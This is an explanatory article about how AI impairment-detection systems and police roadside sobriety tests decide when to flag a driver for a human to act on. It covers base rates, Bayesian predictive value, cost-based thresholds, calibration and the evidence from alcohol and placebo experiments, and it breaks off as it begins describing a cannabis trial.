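# When an AI System Should Hand a Decision to a Human: The Evidence from Roadside Impairment Tests

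## How behavior becomes a flag, at the roadside and in AI systems

Some AI systems infer from a person's behavior a state that nobody can observe directly, such as drunkenness, drowsiness or distress. When the signs look strong enough, the system alerts a human, who decides what to do. Companies and public bodies use these systems in cars, on roads, in schools and in hospitals, and most of the evidence on them is recent. Police officers have made similar inferences about drivers for far longer. In the 1970s, researchers in the United States began measuring how often officers get it right, and people still argue over the answer.

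Acusensus, a road safety technology company, makes a roadside camera system that looks for drivers who may be drunk or drugged. Devon and Cornwall Police in southwest England began testing it in December 2024. According to Dow's *Deep Dive* (2025), the system combines cameras with infrared and radar sensors, and its software tracks how the car moves and how alert the driver's face and eyes appear. The software first builds a baseline of typical driving over about two weeks, according to Highways News' *Acusensus AI camera tech highlighted on national TV*. When a car deviates from that baseline, the system sends the data to police officers further down the road, who decide whether to pull the car over.

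The alert to the police team is a *flag*, a signal from the system that a person's behavior suggests a state that a human should check or act on. The *threshold* is the score or probability above which the system raises a flag. A *handover* passes a decision, or control of a machine, from the AI system to a person. The *receiver* is the person who gets the flag and decides what to do, in this case an officer. Much of the difficulty is in setting the threshold. Geoff Collins, the UK general manager of Acusensus, told Dow that the company didn't yet know how many variables it would have to consider to balance flagging every lapse in concentration against stopping too few cars.

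Handing over control and handing over a decision put different demands on the receiver. When a partly automated car meets a situation its software can't deal with and returns the steering to the driver, the driver has to act within seconds, and a late alert may be no better than none. An officer who gets a flag about a passing car must decide about somebody else, and can follow the car for a while, ask questions or let it go. The roadside evidence bears on decisions about people and much less on control. Handing over control is also a problem if a car's sensors suggest that its driver is drunk, because the obvious receiver is the person the flag is about. A built-in breathalyser that immobilises the car, which Dow also describes, avoids this problem because it involves no handover.

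### From a weaving car to an arrest

US officers learn the roadside procedure from *DWI Detection and Standardized Field Sobriety Testing* (2023), the training manual of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. (DWI stands for driving while impaired.) An April 2025 edition changed little beyond typing errors and formatting, according to *Becoming the NHTSA Expert In the Courtroom* (Palacios, 2025). The procedure has three phases: the vehicle in motion, the conversation with the driver, and the tests. At the end of each phase, the officer decides yes, no, or wait for more evidence. The officer therefore works through a series of thresholds, and the legal standard is higher at the end than at the start. Stopping a car requires reasonable suspicion, which the officer must be able to put into words. An arrest requires probable cause, meaning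 facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe the driver has committed an offense.

While the car is moving, the officer looks for 24 driving cues in four groups: trouble keeping to a lane, odd speed or braking, poor vigilance, such as driving without headlights at night, and poor judgment, such as tailgating. Researchers working for NHTSA started with more than 100 candidate cues, narrowed the list in three field studies covering more than 12,000 stops, and attached probabilities to the cues that remained. The driver of a weaving car has a better than 50 percent chance of being over the limit, and weaving plus any other cue raises the chance to at least 65 percent. For comparison, officers who stop cars at random at night find a drunk driver about 3 percent of the time. The cue probabilities describe cars that officers had some reason to pull over, so they may not hold for a weaving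 car at ten in the morning.

Once the car has stopped, the officer checks for bloodshot eyes, slurred speech and the smell of alcohol on the breath. The questions at the window are also small tests. The officer asks for license and registration together, interrupts the search to ask what day it is, or asks for a middle name, because a drunk person tends to lose track of one task while doing another. Some officers also have the driver recite the alphabet from E to P or count backwards from 68 to 53, though NHTSA concedes that it has not validated these exercises scientifically. NHTSA also wants officers to ask about injuries, disabilities, diabetes, epilepsy and medication. Each of these can be a *medical confound*, an illness, injury, disability or trait that produces the same signs as the state the officer is looking for. The officer then decides whether to order the driver out of the car.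 Some police agencies order every driver out whatever the reason for the stop, so they have no threshold at this point.

Outside the car, the officer gives the driver the three *standard roadside tests*. Each test has a list of clues and a cut-off. Showing enough clues to reach the cut-off counts as a sign that the driver's blood alcohol concentration (BAC) is at or above 0.08 percent, the legal limit in most US states.

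The eye test looks for horizontal gaze nystagmus, an involuntary jerking of the eyes as they turn to the side, which alcohol makes more pronounced. The officer holds a pen or small light 12 to 15 inches from the driver's nose and moves it from side to side. There are three clues for each eye: the eye can't follow the pen smoothly; it jerks distinctly for at least four seconds when turned as far as it will go; and the jerking starts before the eye has turned 45 degrees. The cut-off is four clues out of six. The officer estimates the 45-degree angle by eye. Trainees practice with a square template, but they may not use it on a real suspect.

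In the walk-and-turn, the driver stands heel to toe while listening to instructions, takes nine heel-to-toe steps along a line, turns with a series of small steps, and takes nine back, counting aloud with arms at the sides. The eight clues are losing balance during the instructions, starting too soon, stopping, leaving a gap of half an inch or more between heel and toe, stepping off the line, raising an arm six inches or more, turning incorrectly, and taking the wrong number of steps. Two clues reach the cut-off. The officer counts each kind of mistake once, however often it happens, so a driver who steps off the line twice and raises an arm twice has two clues.

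The one-leg stand has four clues and again a cut-off of two. The driver holds one foot about six inches off the ground and counts aloud for 30 seconds, while the officer watches for swaying, using the arms, hopping and putting the foot down. The length matters because the original research found that many people with a BAC above 0.10 percent can hold the position for 25 seconds, but few can hold it for 30.

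Researchers first set these cut-offs when the usual legal limit was 0.10 percent. States then began lowering the limit to 0.08, and Stuster and Burns (1998) tested the battery against the new figure in *Validation of the Standardized Field Sobriety Test Battery*. They kept the same cut-offs but changed what they indicated. Four eye clues, which had indicated a BAC of at least 0.10, now indicated at least 0.08, and two eye clues indicated at least 0.04. The California Highway Patrol's timeline of the research, *Scientific Studies of the Standardized Field Sobriety Tests*, lists the same cut-offs for all three tests before and after the change. A threshold of this kind is a rule about signs, and what it implies about the hidden state is a separate claim that someone has to check against data each time the definition of that state changes.

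Sources even disagree about which state the tests are meant to detect. NHTSA teaches that a good roadside test exercises the same abilities a person needs to drive safely. Stuster and Burns disagree, writing that the tests estimate BAC and that driving is probably too complex for anyone to measure at the roadside. On their account, if a driver with a high tolerance for alcohol reaches the cut-off and is over the limit, the test result is correct, however well that person was driving.

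NHTSA asks the officer to weigh everything observed since first seeing the car when deciding whether to make an arrest. It stresses that the tests are not pass/fail, and there is no formula for converting the clues into a decision. Where state law and the police agency allow it, the officer may also use a handheld breath tester after the three tests, though its result should rarely be the only ground for arrest. A very low reading from someone who can barely stand suggests drugs or a medical problem rather than alcohol. The formal breath or blood test follows the arrest.

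If alcohol doesn't account for the driver's condition, the arresting officer can ask for a *drug recognition evaluation*, a twelve-step examination by a specially trained officer. It is meant to determine whether the driver is impaired, whether the cause is drugs or a medical condition, and which category of drug is likely. The *12 Step Process*, an outline from the International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP), lists the steps in order. The evaluator (1) reviews the breath test result, (2) interviews the arresting officer, (3) asks about the driver's health and takes a first pulse, (4) examines the eyes, (5) gives four balance and coordination tests, two of them from the standard battery, (6) takes blood pressure, temperature and a second pulse, (7) estimates pupil size under three lighting conditions, (8) checks muscle tone by touch, (9) looks for injection marks and takes a third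 pulse, (10) questions the driver about drug use and (11) forms an opinion. The laboratory test for drugs is step 12, after the evaluator has formed that opinion.

### Counting right and wrong flags

Suppose 100 drivers pass a checkpoint, a system flags some of them, and every driver then gives a blood sample. These numbers are invented.

| | BAC 0.08 or above | BAC below 0.08 | All drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
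| Flagged | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| All drivers | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The *base rate* is the share of people observed who are in the state the system looks for (here 10 percent). *Sensitivity* is the share of people in that state who get a flag (8 of 10, or 80 percent). *Specificity* is the share of people not in that state who get no flag (81 of 90, or 90 percent). The *false alarm rate* is the share of people not in that state who do get a flag (9 of 90, or 10 percent), so it equals one minus specificity. *Predictive value* is the share of flagged people who are in that state. Here, 8 of the 17 flagged drivers are over the limit, or 47 percent. An officer at the car window cares most about predictive value because he or she meets only flagged drivers.

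Writers on the roadside tests haven't always distinguished these quantities. NHTSA gives 68 percent as the accuracy of the walk-and-turn at the old 0.10 limit. Accuracy would normally mean the share of all drivers whom the test puts on the correct side of the limit. Stuster and Burns give the same 68 percent as a predictive value, the share of drivers showing two or more clues who had a BAC of 0.10 or more. In the invented table, accuracy is 89 percent and the predictive value is 47 percent, so readers need to know which one is meant.

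The table also depends on the blood samples, which serve as the *reference standard*, the measurement that evaluators take as the truth. Evaluators need this measurement for people who weren't flagged as well as for those who were. Ordinary police work doesn't provide it, because an officer who wrongly releases a drunk driver may never find out, and sensitivity can't be calculated without a count of such mistakes. Stuster and Burns therefore had officers in San Diego seek a breath, blood or urine sample from every driver who took the tests, including those they released. The officers wrote down an estimate of the driver's BAC before seeking the sample. The study still covered only drivers who had already shown some sign of drinking, so it couldn't count drunk drivers who passed unnoticed.

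### How far the comparison goes

The roadside most resembles the AI case in that neither an officer nor an AI system can see a driver's blood alcohol level. Both have to work from signs such as drifting and slow responses, which also have innocent causes, and a human then has to decide what to do about a particular person. Detecting drivers who are holding phones is much easier because a camera can capture the offense itself. Devon & Cornwall Police have a person review such images before the driver hears anything, and that reviewer only has to look for the phone.

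Roadside testing adds data. The timeline from California Highway Patrol runs from a Los Angeles laboratory study in 1977 to the San Diego field study of 1998, and throughout those years researchers could check officers' judgments against a chemical measurement. There is no blood test for distress, so anyone evaluating a flag for it has to use a weaker reference standard, such as a clinician's opinion or what the person did afterwards.

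The comparison is weaker for the handover itself. At the roadside, one officer usually notices the weaving, smells the alcohol, scores the walk and makes the arrest, so the same person raises the flag and receives it. Data on such officers can show how often the whole process leads to the right outcome, but not how a receiver treats a flag that comes from elsewhere, as it does for the police team down the road from the camera. The drug recognition evaluation comes closer because a second officer takes over the case, but that officer starts by hearing the first one's account.

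Officers and machines also differ in how they apply a threshold. Two officers may disagree about where 45 degrees is in the eye test, and probable cause has no numerical definition. The owner of a camera system can set an exact threshold, apply it to every car and change it overnight. The owner can also rerun last month's recordings to count the flags a new setting would have produced. But a badly chosen threshold will be wrong in the same way for every car. An officer with doubts can keep the driver talking or give another test, whereas a camera by itself covers only the first phase, the vehicle in motion.

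Most drivers in the roadside studies had given an officer some reason to look more closely, so a large share of them had been drinking. But a camera scores all passing traffic, and NHTSA estimates that on average about 2 percent of the drivers on the road at any given time are DWI.

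## What probability theory says about where to set the threshold

Because so few passing drivers are drunk, a camera that is rarely wrong about any one driver can still flag more sober drivers than drunk ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the share of flagged drivers who are sober.

For flags the rule comes down to counting. A system that observes N people raises N × base rate × sensitivity correct flags and N × (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate false ones. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the predictive value, and N cancels out:

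predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

It's often easier to work in odds, meaning the probability that someone is in the state divided by the probability that they aren't. A flag multiplies the odds by a fixed number:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (sensitivity / false alarm rate)

For the invented checkpoint system described earlier, that number is 80/10, or 8, so a flag raises the odds that a driver is over the limit from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of 47 percent, as before. On a road where 2 percent of drivers are over the limit, a flag from the same system raises the odds from 1:49 to 8:49, a probability of 14 percent.

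### 227 billion trips

In 2021 Congress told NHTSA to require drunk-driving detection in new cars. The rule has since stalled, and the agency cites accuracy as one reason. According to NHTSA's report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year. The agency concludes that even a device that is 99.9 percent accurate could make "millions to tens of millions" of errors annually, by stopping sober drivers or failing to stop drunk ones.

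The trip count is a projection from interviews in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *American Driving Survey 2022*. NHTSA also cites an estimate from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. Together these give a base rate of about 0.056 percent, or one trip in roughly 1,800. NHTSA doesn't define accuracy, so suppose that sensitivity and specificity are both 99.9 percent. A year of driving then looks like this:

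| | Impaired trips | Sober trips | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 126.9 million | 226.9 million | 353.7 million |
| Not flagged | 0.1 million | 226.6 billion | 226.6 billion |
| All trips | 127 million | 226.9 billion | 227 billion |

About 36 percent of the flags are correct and about 227 million are false. That is well above NHTSA's range, and the agency doesn't show how it calculated that range. The previous report to Congress, NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), has no error estimate. An accuracy of 99.99 percent would give about 23 million errors and 99.999 percent about 2.3 million, so perhaps someone misplaced a decimal point. Or NHTSA may have been considering only the newest cars. If a tenth of all trips were in cars with the device, the total would again be about 23 million, but the report doesn't mention such a limit.

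Other public estimates have come closer. The consultancy Exponent reported that Ann Carlson, then NHTSA's acting head, spoke of nearly a billion trips a day and said that a device with 99.9 percent accuracy could produce a million false positives. That is correct as a daily figure for her trip count, which is rather higher than the survey's. The Heritage Foundation, a think tank, told NHTSA that a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would still disrupt millions of trips a year. The figure is about 23 million.

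A device that never flagged anybody would be wrong only about the 127 million impaired trips. Its accuracy would be 99.94 percent, higher than that of the device in the table. So accuracy is a poor target when the state being detected is rare. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that judging a system by its accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Accuracy was still the most common measure at two of the three machine learning conferences they surveyed.

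The 36 percent figure is only as reliable as the base rate used to calculate it. The 2 percent in NHTSA's police manual is about 36 times the share implied by the trip figures. The manual's figure counts drivers on the road at a given moment, while the trip figures count episodes in a year. An average over the hours of the day also gives extra weight to the night, when more drivers are drunk. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. At a base rate of 2 percent, 95 percent of the same device's flags would be correct. False flags would fall only slightly, from 227 million to 222 million, but there would be billions of correct flags.

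### What a mistake costs

A 36 percent chance that a driver is drunk seems high enough for a question at the car window but rather low for disabling the car. Turning that intuition into a threshold requires estimating how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Let p be the probability that a particular driver is drunk. Acting is a mistake if the driver is sober, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Doing nothing is a mistake if the driver is drunk, so its expected cost is p × C(miss). Acting is cheaper when the first product is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

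act when p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If missing a drunk driver does 50 units of harm and a brief check does a sober driver 1 unit, the check is worth making when the probability that the driver is drunk is above 1/51, or about 2 percent. If locking a sober driver out of the car does 20 units of harm, the threshold for a lock-out is 20/70, or about 29 percent. The choice of unit doesn't matter, because multiplying every harm by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged. Acting can be right even when the probability is below one half. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

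Doctors have had the same rule since the 1970s. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the treatment threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. A miss loses B and a false alarm causes H, so the two formulas are identical.

Costs are easy to get wrong. Elkan criticizes the cost table that came with a well-known data set on German loan applicants. The table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a bad customer, 1 to turning away a good one, and 0 to a correct decision. But turning a customer away has the same effect on the bank's cash whether or not that person would have repaid, so the costs of turning away good and bad customers should be equal. The equivalent mistake with a flag would be to count the officer's time for false alarms but not for stops of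 drunk drivers. C(miss) has to be the cost of letting a drunk driver go minus the cost of stopping that driver.

Converting the example's invented units to dollars gives a rough check on them. NHTSA puts the social cost of deaths in crashes caused by alcohol at about $165 billion for 2023. Spread over 127 million episodes of impaired driving, that is about $1,300 per trip. On this scale, a brief check in the example costs $26 and a wrongful lock-out costs $520, which could be reasonable for somebody who misses a flight. The $1,300 leaves out injuries and damage, and it combines figures from two years. But it already accounts for nearly all drunk trips ending without a death. A designer who instead used the $14.1 million that NHTSA assigns to a single death as the cost of a miss would overstate the danger of one trip by a factor of about ten thousand.

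If impaired trips are much more common than 127 million, each must be less dangerous, because the number of deaths is known. A device with fixed error rates would then stop more impaired trips but prevent less harm on each, so the two corrections nearly cancel. The 99.9 percent device would prevent about $165 billion of harm and cause about 227 million wrongful lock-outs, so it would break even if each lock-out cost about $730. That figure hardly changes at a base rate of 2 percent, but it assumes that all the deaths are preventable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024) estimates that stopping all trips at or above 0.08 percent would save 10,158 lives a year, which lowers the break-even cost to about $630. So 227 million wrongful lock-outs wouldn't be enough to show that such a device did more harm than good. However, NHTSA knows of no technology that is claimed to come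 near that accuracy.

### A threshold for each action

Because the threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm does, a system that can trigger several actions needs a separate threshold for each. The same action can need two thresholds, depending on when the system takes it. NHTSA says that preventing a car from moving is likely to work well if done before the trip begins, but warns that stopping a car in its lane could have serious unintended consequences. If wrongly locking out a driver before the trip does 20 units of harm and wrongly halting a moving car does 100, the threshold rises from 29 percent for the lock-out to 67 percent for halting the car.

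A minor action can also supply evidence about whether to take a more serious one. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one.

Here is how that works for a flag, keeping the costs from before. Suppose an officer can make a brief check that costs 1 unit per driver, catches 90 percent of drunk drivers and wrongly fails 5 percent of sober ones. For a driver with probability p of being drunk, the expected costs are:

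- do nothing: 50p
- lock the car at once: 20(1 − p)
- check first, and lock the car if the driver fails: 1 + (0.1 × 50p) + (0.05 × 20(1 − p)), which simplifies to 2 + 4p

Checking is better than doing nothing once p exceeds 2/46, or about 4 percent. Locking the car immediately is better than checking only when p exceeds 18/24, or 75 percent. A perfect check would be worth making once p exceeds 2 percent, so this check's errors roughly double the lower threshold. Having a check available raises the threshold for locking the car immediately from 29 to 75 percent.

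If 10,000 drivers pass the invented checkpoint system on a road where 2 percent of drivers are drunk, the system flags 160 of the 200 drunk drivers and 980 of the 9,800 sober ones. The predictive value is 14 percent, which is in the range where a check is worthwhile. If the officers check everyone the system flags, 144 drunk drivers and 49 sober ones fail, so three in four of the drivers they lock out are drunk.

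| Policy | Drunk drivers missed | Sober drivers locked out | Checks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 200 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Lock out every flagged driver | 40 | 980 | 0 | 21,600 |
| Check every driver, ignore flags | 20 | 490 | 10,000 | 20,800 |
| Check flagged drivers, lock out those who fail | 56 | 49 | 1,140 | 4,920 |

Given these numbers, the flag is worth having only if it leads to a check, because acting on it directly is worse than switching the system off.

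The good result depends on the check's errors being independent of the flag's, and a medical condition can make them related. A driver with a balance disorder or a tremor might weave and then fail a balance test for the same reason, and the flag selects such people from the sober majority. If 30 percent of the sober flagged drivers fail the check instead of 5 percent, officers lock out 294 of them and the total cost rises to 9,820, almost as high as doing nothing. After a camera flags a driver, a breath test would be a better second step than another look at the driver's coordination.

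A check must also be able to change the decision. The National Academies describe an exercise test after which a patient has a 98 percent chance of disease if the result is abnormal and a 76 percent chance if it's normal. If the treatment threshold is below 76 percent, the doctor treats the patient either way, so the test is a waste of time.

The arithmetic above treats the check as pass or fail, but most checks yield a graded result. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the best cut-off for such a test depends on how probable the condition was before the test, and that ignoring this leads doctors to test too little. By the same logic, two clues on the walk-and-turn shouldn't have the same consequence for a driver who was weaving at 2 a.m. as for one stopped at noon for a broken tail light. The roadside cut-offs are the same for both, although the officer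 can weigh the rest of the evidence.

NHTSA has considered something like a graded approach for cars. Its *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), the notice that opened the rulemaking in January 2024, raises the possibility of a first phase in which devices would look for drivers at 0.15 percent or above. Sensors would then mistake fewer drivers below 0.08 for drunk ones, but they would miss drivers between 0.08 and 0.15. The notice also warns that an alert isn't always a harmless first step. A drowsy sober driver may respond well and take a break, but a drunk driver may ignore the alert or drive more dangerously.

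Research software for hospitals already applies two thresholds to one score. In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) built models that predict whether an infection will respond to a given antibiotic before the laboratory result arrives. One threshold marks infections for a narrower drug and is set so that at least 95 percent of the infections above it would respond. The other flags infections for a broader drug and may wrongly flag at most 20 percent of treatable infections. In three of the 23 models, more than 95 percent of infections were treatable to begin with, so choosing the narrower drug for everyone met the target without any prediction, just as a device that never flags anyone can score high on accuracy.

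### When the base rate changes

These thresholds only work if the system has good *calibration*. This means, for example, that of the people it gives a 30 percent probability of being impaired, about 30 percent are impaired. Scores that are well calibrated in one place can be badly wrong in another.

Suppose a developer films equal numbers of drunk and sober drivers, and the system learns to give a certain steering pattern a score of 90 percent. That score is correct for the film sample. It means odds of 9:1, and since half the filmed drivers are drunk, the pattern is nine times as common among drunk drivers as among sober ones. On a road where 2 percent of drivers are drunk, the same pattern gives odds of 9:49, or about 16 percent. Where one trip in 1,800 is impaired, it gives about half a percent. A system that compared the raw score with the 29 percent threshold would lock every car that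 showed this pattern on either road. Training samples like this are common. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, write that developers of medical scores often choose more balanced samples on purpose.

The correction takes one line:

corrected odds = stated odds × (odds at the new base rate / odds at the old base rate)

Elkan proves that this is right as long as only the base rate has changed, meaning that drunk drivers look the same in both places and so do sober ones. A developer can either correct the scores or move the threshold by the same factor. Neither changes the order in which the system ranks people, so an evaluation that only measures ranking won't show that the scores need correcting.

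Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested the correction across four US medical centers, training models on three and applying them to the fourth. The average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency shrank from 4.4 to 3.3 percentage points, with improvement in 15 of 20 comparisons. They also tested a much larger shift, using data resampled so that 40 percent of infections were resistant, and the median gap fell from 20 points to 6. The researchers used the fourth center's actual resistance rate, which a hospital wouldn't know in advance, so these results somewhat overstate how well the correction would work in practice.

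The base-rate formula isn't enough if the people look different in the new place. For example, sober drivers at 3 a.m. are more tired than sober drivers at noon and probably weave more. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, studied a training technique that adds artificial examples of the rare class, which changes both what that class looks like and how common it is. The base-rate formula failed to repair the scores, but fitting a new correction to held-out cases with known answers cut the average gap from 6.1 points to 2.1.

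Often nobody knows the new base rate. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, a 2026 paper on medical triage, estimates it from a pilot sample of cases with known outcomes at the new site. It then shifts every score by the same amount on the log-odds scale, so that the average score matches the share of pilot cases with the condition, and tests the result on different people. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) describes a method by Saerens and colleagues that needs no known outcomes at the new site. The method starts with the old base rate as its guess, corrects all the scores for that guess, takes their average as the next guess, and repeats. A pilot sample is hard to use for drunk driving because, at a rate of 0.056 percent, 10,000 random trips would include about six impaired ones.

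The base rate can also change with the time of day on a single road. NHTSA suggests time of day as an extra input for detection systems and notes that most deaths from alcohol-impaired driving occur between 6 p.m. and 3 a.m. For a single decision, as Flores and colleagues point out, a person's score only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold, so a system that triggers checks at 4 percent can mistake 70 percent for 90 percent without changing the decision. If the base rate is uncertain, the scores have to be reliable across a wider range.

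### Disputed costs, unequal burdens and tired receivers

Nobody can say exactly how bad a wrongful lock-out is, and a nurse who misses a shift will judge it differently from the parents of somebody who died in a crash. But every threshold implies a ratio between the harms of the two possible errors, even if nobody wrote it down. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 percent, which means he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Officials who refuse to lock a car until they are 90 percent sure are treating a wrongful lock-out as nine times as bad as a missed drunk driver.

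People who disagree about the ratio can still check whether a decision holds across the range they consider reasonable. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, for example, reports results for thresholds between 5 and 30 percent, where a missed cancer counts for between 19 and about 2.3 times as much as an unnecessary referral. For a driver with a 36 percent chance of being drunk, a brief check is justified whether a miss is 20 or 200 times as bad as a false alarm, since the threshold then lies between 5 and 0.5 percent. But if estimates of the harm from a lock-out run from 5 units to 200, its threshold runs from 9 to 80 percent, and more data on the device won't settle the disagreement.

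It also matters who bears the harm of a false positive. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), the car makers' trade group, told NHTSA that people who never drive drunk make the vast majority of trips and may not tolerate false positives. In medicine, the same patient usually bears the harm of treatment and gets the benefit. Djulbegovic and colleagues therefore let the patient's own values set the threshold, so that someone who weighs the harm of treatment twice as heavily needs twice the probability of disease before accepting it. With a lock-out, the sober driver loses the morning while the benefit goes mostly to strangers, and weighing total harm against total benefit doesn't make that fair.

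How unfair the device is depends on how its errors are distributed among drivers. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *American Driving Survey 2023* (2024) found that drivers averaged 2.43 trips a day in 2023, so the 99.9 percent device would wrongly flag a typical sober driver about once a year. Many people might accept that to prevent some ten thousand deaths. But if the device misreads one person's eyes every morning for a year, that is plainly worse than misreading 365 people once each, even though the number of errors is the same. One remedy is to cap the false alarm rate for each group of drivers as well as overall, and some methods have a proven bound on that rate. Another is to reduce the harm each false alarm does. In the checkpoint example, a brief check before the lock-out reduced the number of sober drivers locked out from 980 to 49.

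Low thresholds also produce many false alarms, and people who get mostly false alarms start to ignore them. With a threshold of 4 percent, an officer may check two dozen sober drivers with borderline scores for each drunk one. The cost rule also assumes that each decision is independent of the others. In *A Consequentialist Critique*, Flores and colleagues distinguish such decisions from those made under a fixed quota, where acting on one case means not acting on another. A roadside team that can check only 200 of 1,140 flagged cars should check the 200 with the highest scores, which raises the threshold in practice.

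The same formulas can account for this. If each check displaces another useful one, so that the loss from it is 5 units instead of 1, the threshold for checking rises from 4 to 13 percent. If tired officers catch only half of the drunk drivers they check, while fresh ones would catch 90 percent, the threshold rises from 4 to about 8 percent. Whoever sets the threshold therefore needs to observe receivers to find out how much worse they perform as false flags accumulate.

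## Experiments that gave people alcohol, cannabis or a placebo

The checkpoint calculations used invented error rates. To measure real ones, researchers need to know for certain who is impaired, and they can get close by controlling what each person takes. Several teams have given volunteers alcohol, cannabis or a placebo, then had police officers judge them without knowing what each volunteer had taken.

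### Vodka and orange juice in Los Angeles

The standard roadside tests come from an experiment that NHTSA funded in the 1970s. Burns and Moskowitz (1977), in *Psychophysical Tests for DWI Arrest*, gave 238 volunteers vodka and orange juice over 90 minutes, in doses meant to produce a BAC of 0, 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15 percent. The placebo drinks had a little alcohol floating on top so that they smelled alcoholic. Ten police officers, each with one day of training, put the volunteers through six tests and decided whether they would arrest each one at the roadside under the old 0.10 percent limit.

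The officers would have arrested 54 of the 64 people at or above the limit, a sensitivity of 84 percent. They would also have arrested 47 of the 174 people below it, a false alarm rate of 27 percent. So nearly half of their 101 arrests would have been mistakes, which Burns and Moskowitz called unacceptable. Overall, 76 percent of the decisions were correct, compared with 73 percent if the officers had released everybody.

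The study's better-known figure, 83 percent, is the accuracy of a scoring rule, not of the officers. The researchers added up each person's test scores and chose the total that best separated people above the limit from people below it. That cut-off classified 83 percent of the volunteers correctly. A second analysis picked out the three most useful tests, which became the standard battery, and did equally well. In both cases the researchers fitted the rule to the same 238 people they used to measure its accuracy, which tends to make a rule look more accurate than it is.

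The fitted cut-off also reduced false alarms from 47 to 20 but raised misses from 10 to 20. Burns and Moskowitz suspected that the officers had used a lower threshold than they would on the street, because a wrongful arrest in a laboratory has no consequences. Of the 47 false alarms, 24 were close calls, involving people whose dose should have brought them to 0.10 percent but didn't. With a limit of 0.08 percent, only 30 of the 101 arrests would have been wrong, and the researchers took this as one reason to lower the limit.

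Not all the errors were close calls. The officers would have arrested six of the 79 people who had no alcohol in their blood. These six had trouble with balance and walking, and the researchers describe them as loud and jocular. Five of them showed almost no jerking of the eyes, but most of the officers were new to the eye test and seem to have given it little weight.

Tharp, Burns and Moskowitz (1981), in *Development and Field Test of Psychophysical Tests for DWI Arrest*, tried the three chosen tests on 297 new volunteers, about half of whom came back for a second session. Ten officers estimated each person's BAC, and 81 percent of the estimates fell on the correct side of 0.10. This is better evidence than the 83 percent because the officers were judging new people, but placing every case below 0.10 would have been right 72 percent of the time. The officers missed 45 of the 125 cases at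 or above 0.10 and wrongly placed 38 of the other 316 there. The report gives the false positives as 9 percent, which is their share of all sessions. The false alarm rate, their share of the sessions below 0.10, is 12 percent.

Those figures concern the officers' BAC estimates. When the officers had to say what they would do, they "arrested" 11 percent of the placebo group at the first session and judged 18 percent too impaired to drive. Some of this was probably a real placebo effect. Light drinkers told the officers they were much too drunk to drive. Few people would volunteer that at the roadside, so the problem may be smaller there than in the laboratory.

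The scores also depended on who scored them. When volunteers came back for a second session on the same dose, their two walk-and-turn scores correlated at 0.72 if the same officer tested them both times and 0.34 if different officers did. Their BACs were almost the same in both sessions.

### Testing people who have taken nothing

Testing only sober people is a simpler way to measure false alarms. In *Standardized Field Sobriety Test*, Yoshizuka, Perry and colleagues (2014) pooled results from 185 healthy volunteers who had done the three standard tests at the start of other experiments, before taking any drug. Forty-nine of them (26 percent) failed at least one test. Forty failed the walk-and-turn, 13 the one-leg stand and only four the eye test.

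The raters were researchers trained with NHTSA's manual, so the study can't show how police officers would have scored the same people. It also counts failing any one test as failing the battery, whereas an officer might release a driver who stumbled while walking the line but had steady eyes. The 26 percent is therefore best read as the false alarm rate of that strict rule.

Yoshizuka and colleagues also calculate a predictive value of 81 percent by combining their sober volunteers with 234 drunk drivers from the San Diego field study by Stuster and Burns. In that combined group, 56 percent of people were drunk. If only 10 percent were drunk and the error rates stayed the same, the predictive value would be 27 percent.

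The difficulty may lie partly in the tasks themselves. In a 1994 experiment, Spurgeon Cole and Ronald Nowaczyk, whose critique of the research is *Separating Myth from Fact* (2007), showed police officers videotapes of sober people. The officers judged more of the people impaired when the tapes showed them doing roadside tests than when the tapes showed them doing ordinary things such as walking normally. Standing heel to toe while listening to instructions is unfamiliar, and some people are bad at it.

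### The San Diego cannabis trial

Police also use these tests on drivers they suspect of having taken cannabis. The most informative experiment on this is *Evaluation of Field Sobriety Tests for Identifying Drivers* (Marcotte, Umlauf and colleagues, 2023), which studied 184 cannabis users in San Diego. About two-thirds smoked one cigarette containing THC, the main intoxicating substance in cannabis, and the rest smoked one placebo cigarette with almost none. The researchers told everyone to smoke the way they would at home to get high. Half an hour later, the typical member of the THC group rated their high at 64 out of 100, compared with 13 in the placebo group.

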